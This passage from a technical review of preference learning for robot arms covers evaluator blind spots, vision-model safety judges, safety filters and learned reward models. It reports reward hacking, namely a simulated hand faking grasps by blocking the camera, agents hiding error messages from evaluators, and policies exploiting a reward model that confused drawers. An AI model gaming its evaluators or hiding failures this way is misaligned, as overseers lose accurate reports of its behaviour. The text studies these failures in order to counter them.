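The comparisons then cover what people can see, and a sensor covers the rest. Someone must still choose w, and if it is too small, the robot will learn movements that look better but use high torque.

### Can a model catch what people miss?

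Vision-language models might be suited to checking thousands of hours of video because they don't get bored. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested eleven of them on recordings of a simulated arm working near a wine bottle, a milk carton and a book. Each question named one or two objects for the arm to avoid. The arm failed if it touched, moved or toppled a named object, even indirectly by pushing something else into it.

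The models had to label single frames as safe or unsafe, choose the safer of two frames, and decide whether a one-second series of ten frames contained any failure. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Unsafe frames caught | Safe frames recognized | Safer frame chosen | Unsafe one-second windows caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56% | 95% | 58% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 91% | 65% | 36% |
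| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 86% | 36% | 50% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33% | 95% | 53% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The two strongest models missed nearly half of the unsafe frames and more than 60% of the unsafe windows. Their overall accuracy on windows was about 55%. Models that always answered "safe" scored 31.5%, so about 68.5% of the windows contained a failure, and always answering "unsafe" would have scored higher than every model. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most unsafe frames, but it also flagged 64% of the safe ones as unsafe.

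The models scored lower on windows than on single frames, although seeing several frames should have helped with failures that unfold over time. The two tests used different samples, so the lower scores don't prove that the extra frames did harm. The scores for pairs aren't detection rates, because in a quarter of the pairs neither frame showed a failure, and the right answer was the frame with the gripper farther from the object. In another quarter both frames showed a failure, and the right answer was the less serious one.

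Part of the difficulty is basic perception. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 identified the object in the gripper 74% of the time, and most of the other models did so less than half the time. Wang and colleagues also found that some models, in their written explanations, described a wall filling the arm camera's view but ruled out a collision because no overlap or damage was visible. In frames from real recordings of a robot moving among people, GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether the robot was within a meter of the person wearing the camera 52% of the time, no better than chance, and its distance estimates were only weakly related to the measured distances.

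Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason not to let current ones decide alone which moments are safe. They could still flag moments for a person to check. In the frame test, about 92% of the frames that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 flagged as unsafe were unsafe, but half of all the test frames were unsafe, and the percentage would be much lower if collisions were rare.

### Marking moments and measuring contact

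If a program knows when a contact happened, it can choose clips that include the contact and point it out to evaluators. In the earlier calculation, 28 of the 1,400 clips came from runs with a contact, but fewer than six showed it. If the program placed those clips around the recorded contacts, all 28 would show one, and an on-screen marker would make each contact hard to miss. This is a promising use of the replay buttons in *FARPLS*, though nobody has measured how much they improve detection.

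A simulator records contacts automatically. A physical arm needs force or touch sensors, or has to infer contact from its motors, and neither *FARPLS* nor Luo and colleagues tested that. Detecting a contact isn't enough to identify a mistake, since an arm has to touch things to do its job. Luo and colleagues check which objects touch. For example, the gripper may touch the object it has to carry, but that object must not hit a pair of glasses. One participant in the *FARPLS* trial pointed out that some collisions are harmless while others cause serious damage, and *FARPLS* suggests using the force of the impact to tell them apart.

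### Keeping safety separate from preference

Evaluators can also be asked whether either clip contains something unsafe, in addition to which clip they prefer. They then know what to watch for, which may be one reason the reviewers in the *SAFESTAGE* test did so well. Their answers also record when both clips are unacceptable, which a comparison can't. A comparison can rank states by safety, but it doesn't show where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies, as Tabbara and colleagues point out about their pairs of frames.

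The answers to the second question can become a *constraint*, a limit that the policy has to respect whatever else it achieves. Suppose the comparisons produce a reward of 1 point for each second saved and −5 for a bump. A route that saves 8 seconds but causes one bump comes out 3 points ahead, so training favors the bump. Raising the penalty to 20 points only changes the price, and a shortcut that saves 21 seconds would still be worth it. A constraint sets up the problem differently:

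maximize the average total reward, subject to: chance of a bump per run ≤ 1%

If at most 1% of runs may involve a collision, a policy that collides in 2% of them is unacceptable, however much time it saves. Somebody has to choose the 1%, but at least the choice is explicit and doesn't depend on how a few comparisons happened to weigh speed against contact.

A constraint can also score a run by its worst moment instead of its total. For example, a robot arm might pass a bottle in two runs, each with ten measurements of how far the arm stays outside the minimum allowed distance. In the first run, this margin is 10 cm nine times and −1 cm once. In the second, it is always 3 cm. The first run has the higher total (89 cm versus 30 cm), but the worst-moment rule ranks the second higher because its arm never comes closer than the minimum distance.

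Tabbara and colleagues build a *safety filter* on this principle. A network estimates the worst margin that lies ahead:

safety value = the smaller of (margin now, best safety value reachable from the next state)

The filter checks each action the policy proposes. If the action's safety value is high enough, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the filter tries many alternatives and, among those with a high enough safety value, picks the one closest to the original. The table shows the results for two simulated tasks, with 50 scenes each, in which the robot had to avoid the objects named in a written rule.

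| Task and filter | Task success | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Move a block, no filter | 100% | 76% |
| Move a block, filter uses cameras | 40% | 46% |
| Move a block, filter knows exact positions | 60% | 46% |
| Wipe a table, no filter | 62% | 84% |
| Wipe a table, filter uses cameras | 6% | 72% |
| Wipe a table, filter knows exact positions | 9% | 48% |

For wiping, success means the share of dirt that the robot removed. The filter reduced collisions in every case, but it was far from reliable and greatly lowered task success. Some of the lost success had been unsafe, since the unfiltered robot got credit for moving the block even when it hit something. But with the filter, the wiping robot often jittered in front of an obstacle and stopped making progress. The filter also learned from distances measured by the simulator, because the researchers judged vision-language models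 too unreliable to supply the labels. The test therefore doesn't show how well a constraint would work with safety labels from people.

Adding a description of the specific hazard to each instruction is simpler, but it worked badly when Luo and colleagues tried it. The share of attempts that were both successful and safe fell from 9.8% to 5.9%, mainly because the robots completed fewer tasks. A policy can't be expected to respond to such warnings if it never learned to connect them with different movements.

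### Asking about danger before it happens

All of these remedies wait for the robot to do something unsafe. ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced in 2020, has people judge imagined behavior first. A network learns from existing recordings how the environment responds to actions. The program then uses that network to generate hypothetical trajectories, and a person assigns rewards to them. It searches for four kinds of trajectory:

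- **High predicted reward.** These can expose behavior that the reward model wrongly likes.
- **Low predicted reward.** These can include dangers, and also harmless behavior that the model wrongly dislikes.
- **High disagreement.** These are cases in which an ensemble of reward models gives conflicting scores.
- **High novelty.** These differ from anything the person has already judged.

The program can therefore generate a scene of a car leaving the road, request feedback on it, and correct the reward model before the real policy starts to act, without waiting for a rare crash to appear in a random clip. In tests on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game, ReQueST learned to detect unsafe states, and its rewards carried over to new starting conditions better than those from earlier methods. Simulated users gave all the answers, so the tests didn't show whether people could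 judge the generated scenes.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect objects in a first-person 3D world. Human contractors supplied safe trajectories, from which a neural network learned to simulate the world. Contractors then gave feedback on the simulated video. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning.

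This is the strongest evidence here that human feedback on imagined danger can make an agent safer, but the agent moved through a virtual world rather than handling objects with a physical arm. Contact is harder to predict correctly than movement through open space. A network trained on few examples of cups tipping over may show a cup staying upright after a knock, and the evaluator would then approve the movement that knocked it. If the network produces only images, the evaluator can't see the force of the knock in the imagined clip, just as they couldn't in a real one.

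## Robots that exploited what evaluators could not see

When an evaluator overlooks a collision, the mistake may be isolated. But if a behavior regularly looks better on video than it is, the reward learned from evaluators' answers will be high for that behavior, and training will make it more common. The best-documented example is a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it was grasping an object.

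### The hand in front of the camera

In a June 2017 post about preference learning, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp items but instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators saw the scene from one angle, from which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. The team then added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which OpenAI said addressed the problem.

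OpenAI published a short animation of the failure but no figures. It didn't report how many training runs ended this way, how often evaluators mistook hovering for grasping, or how reliably the robot grasped things once the white lines were added. The accompanying paper by Christiano and colleagues doesn't mention a grasping task in its main text or appendices. Later accounts, including DeepMind (2020) and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), add no measurements. The case shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is or whether the lines fixed it.

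### How training produces a fake grasp

OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators", which sounds like a plan. The training loop can produce the same behavior without one. OpenAI didn't publish the history of the run, but a likely sequence is:

1. **The hand covers the object by accident.** Early in training the hand moves almost at random. In a few clips it passes in front of the object, which looks like the start of a grasp, and evaluators prefer those clips.
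2. **The reward model scores hovering and grasping alike.** It may receive the exact positions of the hand and the object, which would be enough to tell the two apart. But the evaluators' answers treat them the same, so the model learns to give them the same reward.
3. **The policy learns the easier one.** To grasp the object, the hand has to reach one particular place and close its fingers at the right moment. To cover it, the hand can be anywhere along the line from the camera to the object. Random variation therefore leads to hovering sooner, and the policy can repeat it more reliably.
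4. **The new clips reinforce the habit.** Evaluators now see mostly hovering, and they approve of it.

At no point does the policy need any information about the evaluator or the camera. It only has to repeat whatever earned reward.

Even a robot that can already grasp may lose this skill. Suppose one policy grasps the object in 60% of attempts and visibly misses in the rest. Another never grasps it but looks successful in 90% of attempts. An evaluator who believes every apparent grasp compares one clip from each:

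- In 36% of pairs, only the fake looks successful (0.9 × 0.4).
- In 6% of pairs, only the real grasp looks successful (0.6 × 0.1).
- In the other 58%, both clips look successful or both look like failures, and the evaluator calls a tie.

Evaluators choose the policy that never grasps six times as often as they reject it. Collecting more comparisons would only make this result more certain. The policy that does try to grasp would need to succeed more than 90% of the time to be chosen more often than it is rejected.

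In this failure, the reward model can predict every evaluator's answer and still reward the wrong behavior. Testing it on held-out answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because those answers come from people who watched through the same camera. In causal confusion, by contrast, the labels are correct but the reward model relies on the wrong feature.

### Few other cases on record

First-hand reports of robots exploiting a person's limited view are scarce. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Among their examples of agents gaming a reward, only the 2017 robot hand exploited the limits of what a person could see.

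Two other examples are easy to confuse with the robot hand, whose video was misleading. In a boat-racing video game, an agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly, which earned about 20% more points than human players scored. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents rode on boxes to get into shelters, because the physics engine let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The boat agent exploited a badly chosen score, and the hide-and-seek agents exploited the simulator. Anyone watching a video of either could have seen that something was wrong, so human comparisons might have helped.

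The closest other example is an artificial test from 2024, described by Lang and Forré (2025) in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. A simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the policy learned to approach the ghost. More evidence comes from language models, which have misled people who had too little time or expertise to check their answers.

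The lack of reported robot cases is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. A successful fake looks like a success to the evaluator, so a team will notice it only by checking in some other way. Many projects also test with synthetic labels, which come from a program that knows the exact state and so has no blind spot to exploit.

### What a limited view does to the reward

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what preference learning does when evaluators see only part of what happened. They had AI assistants in mind, but the theory applies to any agent that acts step by step.

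In their model, an evaluator watches a video and considers what might really have happened. The *apparent return* is the average true return of those possibilities, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. The evaluator compares videos according to the Bradley–Terry rule, using apparent returns in place of true ones. A program designed as if the evaluator saw everything will learn the apparent return and train the policy to maximize it.

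For each rollout, the evaluator's error is one of two quantities:

overestimate = max(0, apparent return − true return)

underestimate = max(0, true return − apparent return)

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, both relative to a reference policy such as the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher apparent return, and evaluators overestimate it more.
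- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower true return, and evaluators underestimate it less. It gives up some real value to make its good behavior visible.

They prove that if training on apparent returns produces a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't also have the highest apparent return, then the trained policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a view without random noise, so that the same events always look the same. It rests on one equation:

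average apparent return − average true return = average overestimate − average underestimate

Switching from the truly best policy to the trained one raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the gap between them grows. The gap can grow only if overestimates rise or underestimates fall. In the grasping example, the honest policy has an apparent and a true return of 0.6, while the hovering policy has an apparent return of 0.9 and a true return of 0. The hovering policy's average overestimate is 0.9, so this is deceptive inflation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result: a worse policy can win only if the extra error in its favor is at least as large as its loss in true return. Here the extra error is 0.9 and the loss is 0.6.

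In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an agent gets 1 point for installing a graphics driver. It can then try to install a second package, which gains it 10 points if it works and loses it 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure loses it 6 points instead of 5. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log ends after the driver, the agent either stopped there (1 point in total) or hid a failure (−5 in total).

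The table shows each policy's average return in two situations. In the first, the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. In the second, it works 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| Policy | True return, first case | Apparent return, first case | True return, second case | Apparent return, second case |
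|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors because a silent log looks better than a visible failure. Hiding them would stop being the better strategy only if the evaluator's suspicion rose above 83%. In the second case, the evaluator is that suspicious. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, but the evaluator would see that as a cover-up. The agent therefore learns to overjustify, attempting a further installation that usually fails just to show that it has nothing to hide. A robot arm might similarly turn every can toward the camera for several seconds before putting it down.

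More suspicious evaluators wouldn't solve the grasping problem either. Lang and colleagues give an example in which no way of answering leads to the best policy, and the same reasoning applies to the robot hand. If real and fake grasps look identical, the program learns the same value for both, whatever the evaluators answer. If this value is higher than that of a visible miss, the robot learns to hover, because hovering visibly fails less often than grasping. If it's lower, the robot learns to miss on purpose. If the values are equal, the robot has no reason to grasp.

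An evaluator who knew exactly how each policy behaves could avoid this, because they would know that the hovering hand never grasps anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if such an evaluator also reasons perfectly, the average apparent return equals the true one. They call this case unrealistic. Real evaluators know a policy mostly from the same clips that misled them.

### Clearer views

White lines were a sensible first remedy because the evaluators had trouble judging depth. But the lines help only if evaluators use them, and depth cues can't show whether the fingers are gripping. A hand at the right distance, with its fingers around the object but not touching it, could still pass for a grasp.

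A second camera at a right angle to the first would show the gap between a hovering hand and the object. In the earlier example, the second camera would have to expose more than a third of the fake grasps to bring the hovering policy's apparent success below 60%. Extra views help people detect contact, as they did for the expert in Wang and colleagues' test. But a second camera wouldn't rule out every fake, because training would then favor any pose that looks right from both angles. In a crowded bin, other objects may block both views.

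A simulator can replay a recorded run from any angle, so an easy improvement is to pick the angle at random after the run, which prevents the hand from consistently blocking the view. If hovering looks like grasping from one angle in six, its apparent success rate falls from 90% to 15%, well below that of the policy that actually grasps the object. Nobody appears to have tested this on the grasping task. It also wouldn't expose fingers that surround the object without gripping it, because they look convincing from most angles.

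Instructions can help when evaluators know that they can't see something. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to rate a pendulum they could see standing up above one that was off the screen. This rule rewards the policy for staying in view. Pressing "can't tell" doesn't, because the program discards that pair. But the rule wouldn't have helped with the hand that only appeared to grasp, because those evaluators thought they were seeing a real grasp. If evaluators apply the rule too strictly, it could also produce overjustification, where the robot uses slower or clumsier movements because they are easier to see.

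### Probing the grasp

The robot can also show whether a grasp is real, for example by lifting the object. Murray, Gupta and Cakmak tested this in *Learning to Grasp in Clutter with Interactive Visual Failure Prediction*, using a Stretch robot that picked items from densely packed warehouse bins. After closing its gripper, the robot repeatedly lifted and pulled the item slightly without taking it out of the bin. Twelve people chose grasps by remote control, watched the resulting images and labeled each grasp a success or a failure. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels.

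| What the classifier saw | Accuracy, familiar objects | Accuracy, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| No probing | 46% | 41% |
| 0.5 seconds of probing | 72% | 64% |
| 1 second | 81% | 75% |
| 2 seconds | 94% | 90% |

Without the probing movement, the classifier was no better than guessing. Murray and colleagues didn't test how well people judge grasps without it, so these figures show how much information the movement adds, not how much it helps evaluators.

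The researchers also used the classifier's verdict as a reward. Over 50 rounds of 64 grasps, the robot's success rate rose from 57% to 73% on familiar objects and from 49% to 63% on new ones. A pick counted as successful only if the robot removed the right item and nothing else, so the policy was improving at the real task. Over those 3,200 grasps, there was no sign that it was mainly learning to fool the classifier.

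In a separate one-hour comparison, 96% of the labels collected by probing were correct. The remaining 4% could become a problem with longer training if the errors cluster around one kind of grasp that the policy can repeat. Murray and colleagues used a fixed probe designed for one task and note that it may not work for others. Lifting and pulling tests whether an object is secure, but not whether the gripper is crushing it. The policy being trained also shouldn't control the probe, because it could learn to probe so gently that even a poor grasp passes.

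### Sensor readings

Contact readings, from a simulator or from touch sensors, would show when a hand is only hovering in front of the object. Evaluators could see these readings next to the video, or a program could reject any apparent grasp without contact.

But sensors also miss some failures. Murray and colleagues point out that touch sensing can't detect when a gripper has picked up two objects instead of one, a common failure in crowded bins. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which a search program designed electronic circuits that were supposed to produce a steady wave. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by picking up radio signals from nearby computers. The circuit's output looked stable during the 2 milliseconds that the scoring program measured, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly.

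Turning a sensor reading into a reward also requires a handwritten rule, which preference learning is meant to avoid. If the rule rewards contact, the robot may learn to press a finger against the object without lifting it. A team can instead keep one camera or sensor out of training and use it only to check finished policies. This would make it easy to catch a policy that appears to succeed 90% of the time without any recorded contact. The check reveals only failures that the instrument can detect, and it becomes less independent each time the team changes the training in response to the results.

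### Modeling what the evaluator believes

If better views aren't available, the program can try to account for the evaluator's mistake. Lang and Forré apply this idea to the 2017 hand. Suppose an evaluator approves a clip of the hand hovering because they believe it is holding the ball. If that belief is known, the program can assign the approval to grasping, which the evaluator meant to reward, and train the robot to grasp.

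Even with exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, this may not be enough. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the return only up to a constant and what they call the *ambiguity*. This consists of every change to the rewards that leaves the apparent return of every possible video the same. Suppose an evaluator thinks an apparent grasp is real with 80% probability. If a real grasp is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0, the clip has an apparent return of:

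0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

But a value of 0 for grasping and 4 for hovering also gives 0.8. If the program learned those values, the robot would hover. Clips in which the evaluator can clearly see the hand hovering would show that hovering is worth 0, so grasping must be worth 1. A few clear views can therefore be very useful when modeling beliefs, and are sometimes necessary.

Lang and colleagues tested the approach in four versions of their software examples, including the two in the earlier table. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the agent still learned to hide errors. The conditions were very favorable, with only a handful of states, a program in place of the evaluator, and exact knowledge of its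 beliefs.

With real people, the program would have to estimate what they believe. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in this estimate cause only small errors in the learned return, as long as the evaluator's answers leave no ambiguity about the reward. When several rewards fit the answers, some of them lead to worse policies than ignoring the evaluator's beliefs would.

Lang and Forré also consider it unrealistic to describe a person's beliefs as probabilities over every possible sequence of events. They propose using features instead, such as how strongly the evaluator believes the ball is in the hand. The program wouldn't need the person's exact list of features, as long as its own list could represent every judgment the person's could. They suggest building such a list from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical. Li and colleagues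 object that belief models still depend on states that somebody specifies by hand, which doesn't suit open-ended tasks. This is less of a problem for a single grasping task, where a designer could list the main possibilities: holding the object, touching it or hovering in front of it. The designer would still have to find out how likely evaluators watching a clip think each possibility is, which could vary between people and change as they learn what to look for.

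## When a vision model does the judging

Vision-language models can answer queries at any hour, so researchers first used them to replace the person in the training loop. Researchers then built general *visual reward models*, which score robot video against a written instruction. These models are much cheaper than human evaluators, but they make consistent mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

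### From comparing images to scoring video

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the usual training loop but has a vision-language model make the comparisons. The program picks two camera images at random from the robot's experience and sends them to the model with a short description of the goal. The model first describes how well each image achieves the goal. In a second request, it receives this analysis and either picks the better image or reports no discernible difference. The program discards pairs without a preference, fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley–Terry rule, and trains the policy with PEBBLE.

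On six of seven simulated tasks, all but cloth folding, the vision model's labels worked at least as well as synthetic labels from the true reward. When the researchers asked the model to score single images from 0 to 1 instead, results were worse on all seven tasks. For opening a drawer, the learned reward stayed at zero, probably because the model had scored most images 0.

As with people, the model's answers were less reliable when the two images were similar. A bigger limitation is that a still image can show an open drawer, but not how hard the arm pulled or what it hit on the way. On three tasks, the researchers also made the robot transparent so that the model would focus on the object, which would hide most contacts between the arm and its surroundings.

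Using a general-purpose model's scores directly as the reward can fail completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained this way on a simulated nut-assembly task earned more and more predicted reward but never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how rewording the instruction changes the reward for the same trajectory.

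Researchers have therefore trained models specifically for this job. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced two models that rate the progress of a complete run on a scale of 1 to 5. Large robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the team created failures by pairing successful videos with the wrong instructions and by cutting videos short. On a test set of 2,831 runs checked by people, the larger model scored best of the 22 compared. On physical robots, its rewards also produced better policies than those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though rewards from people still worked better.

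### How Robometer makes its own comparisons

Robometer, the general reward model from Liang and colleagues, starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Its training set holds 1,059,370 trajectories. A program repeatedly draws two videos from it and decides which is better by one of three rules:

- **Different quality.** Both videos have the same instruction, but one run got further than the other. The program prefers that run.
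- **Different tasks.** The videos show different tasks, and the program picks one of the two instructions. It prefers the matching video and sets the other's progress to zero.
- **Rewinding.** The program takes a successful video and makes a second version that runs partly or wholly backward. It prefers the forward version.

Robometer receives eight frames from each video, so it can't use length as a clue. Training then minimizes the sum of three losses:

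total loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy loss for comparisons. The progress loss compares the model's estimate of progress at each frame with a target, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful demonstration. The success loss measures how well the model predicts at each frame whether the task is complete. Most failed attempts have no progress labels, so the model learns from them mainly through comparisons.

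Robometer looks at both videos together when it predicts a preference. Scoring each video separately and applying the Bradley–Terry rule worked much worse. In a test on failed, partly successful and successful runs from new scenes, rankings were scored from −1 (reversed) to 1 (perfect). The joint version scored 0.64 and the Bradley–Terry version 0.33. A version trained on progress alone scored 0.31, and adding comparisons that included no failed attempts raised that to 0.54. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

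The ranking gains carried over to robot learning. A physical arm had to take a bowl out of a crowded dish rack, and its pretrained policy succeeded 20% of the time. After about 40 minutes of practice, success reached 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm moved the wrong object. During training, it produced 45 false detections of success and 6 correct ones, while Robometer produced 18 correct detections and no false ones.

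A program orders the pairs in Robometer's comparisons, although people performed many of the demonstrations. The closest it comes to human comparison is a set of 12,379 trajectories that came with progress scores from human evaluators. The evaluators scored each run on its own, and the program uses those scores to order pairs. The three rules also leave out much of what people might care about. They rank a run that knocks over a cup but finishes the task above a careful run that stops short. Two complete successes at the same task don't form a different-quality pair, so the model can't learn from the labels to prefer the gentler one.

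### What eight frames can miss

If eight frames are spread evenly over a 10-second run, they are about 1.43 seconds apart (10 / 7). A 0.2-second contact then coincides with a frame about 14% of the time (0.2 / 1.43). Robometer would miss about six out of seven such contacts unless they left a visible trace, such as a toppled can.

That calculation applies when a program requests one score at the end of a run. Robometer can also score a run as it unfolds, and each request then includes the first frame and the current one. If the requests are frequent enough, one will include the contact, but later ones may leave it out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may lose track of important past events in very long tasks.

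The training data also has gaps, because the researchers stored at most 32 frames per trajectory, or one every 0.32 seconds for a 10-second recording. About 38% of 0.2-second contacts would fall between the stored frames. Even when a bump is visible in a successful demonstration, the progress target keeps rising through it, so this part of the training doesn't train the model to give the bump a lower score.

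Even when a frame shows the contact, a vision-language model may miss it, since these models are still poor at recognizing collisions. Liang and colleagues also note that Robometer can't measure contact forces or how stable a grasp is, and that they didn't train it to recognize safety-critical states. They suggest adding a separate output trained on safety labels.

### The right drawer and the wrong one

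A policy can also exploit a mistake that is clearly visible in the final frame. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A run succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open, and counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm instead opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

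The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 practice runs each. For some copies, the reward was Robometer's end-of-run estimate of the probability of success. For others, used as a control, the simulator calculated the reward from how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, over 512 test runs per policy.

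| Reward | Policies trained | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-drawer failures both rose in all five policies trained with Robometer's reward. With the simulator's reward, success rose at least as much, and the small change in wrong-drawer failures could have been due to chance. The task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, so the learned reward caused the extra failures. Robometer's published recipe, which rewards predicted progress at every step and stops once success looks likely, didn't prevent them.

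The success figures also include runs with unwanted behavior. The researchers repeated the experiment to get eight policies for each of the two main rewards. With Robometer, about half of the 10-point gain in success came from runs in which the arm opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one more than 20 mm further out. Successes without this side effect rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the simulator's reward.

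The researchers then ran some of the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each kind of policy. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% for policies trained against Robometer, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's reward, so a team watching only the success rate would have thought that training against Robometer had gone well.

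### Why overall accuracy hid the fault

Before training, Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall, but did barely better than chance when the failures were all wrong-drawer ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1 and a coin flip gets 0.5. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer got 0.850 across all failures and 0.539 on wrong-drawer failures alone.

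The overall figure is high because most failures were easy to recognize. Of 424 failed runs, 352 opened neither drawer far enough to count, and Robometer gave successes a higher score than these 91.4% of the time. The remaining 72, or 17%, were wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is the weighted average:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored above every success, overall accuracy would still have been about 0.76. A model can therefore have fairly high overall accuracy while being completely wrong about one kind of failure.

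Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out runs and the success of policies trained on it. That result came from three simulated tasks and mostly versions of one model at different stages of training. It suggests that accuracy is useful for choosing between such versions, but it can't rule out a fault they share.

Luo and colleagues traced the drawer fault by rescoring the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer does use the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", runs that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than runs that opened the top one, 0.75 against 0.60. The scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer but didn't reliably reflect which drawer. The different-tasks rule in Robometer's training should help, but Robometer can tell many of those pairs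 apart by the action or the scene alone. The researchers recommend adding videos of the same action on another object in the same scene.

### Which outcomes grow

Reinforcement learning for a pretrained policy often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting behavior. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result is to multiply the probability of each run by exp(score / β), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. A simplified version gives every run its outcome's average score:

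new share = old share × exp(average score / β) / total over all outcomes

The table applies this to the drawer task, with β set to 0.5 for illustration. Luo and colleagues report the first two average scores and the overall average of 0.32, which together imply an average of about 0.18 for the other failures.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Multiplier | Predicted share | Measured share |
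|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% | 48% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common during training, even though they score slightly below successes, because they can replace any other run and they score above the average of 0.32. Training therefore replaces low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

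The close match in the table depends partly on the choice of β. When the researchers used the score of every run and set β to match the measured rise in reward, they predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer policies, success actually rose by 10.0 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.2. The rule correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the increase in failures, perhaps because it can only reweight behavior that the starting policy already shows, while real training also creates new behavior.

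If training favors high scores more strongly, the highest-scoring runs dominate what the policy learns. The researchers also trained simpler policies that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which the robot's controller turned into movements. In one of these tests, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 runs, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Tracking success would have exposed that problem, but in the main experiment success and the fault both increased.

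### Predicting the result before training

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a second task, in which an arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, partly because half of its demonstrations showed the decoy being stacked. The main alternative to a wrong stack was therefore a correct one, and the rule compares the average scores of those two outcomes.

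The researchers predicted the outcome for each of three arrangements before training. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when they used a cube from the second position. With a nearly red decoy there, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the rule predicted more wrong stacks. Training on Robometer's scores raised them from 20% to 69%, while training on the simulator's success signal eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, correct stacks scored higher, and Robometer training eliminated the wrong ones. The same happened in the third arrangement, where the target was back in the first position but some runs had a blue decoy that Robometer could easily tell apart from the target.

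These are strong tests because the predictions were made before the results and included cases where nothing should go wrong. They also show that the check requires some knowledge of the policy. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, above the 0.34 average for all runs. Comparing them with that average, as on the drawer task, would have caused a false alarm.

The resulting check has four steps:

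1. Run the starting policy, without training it.
2. Label every run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

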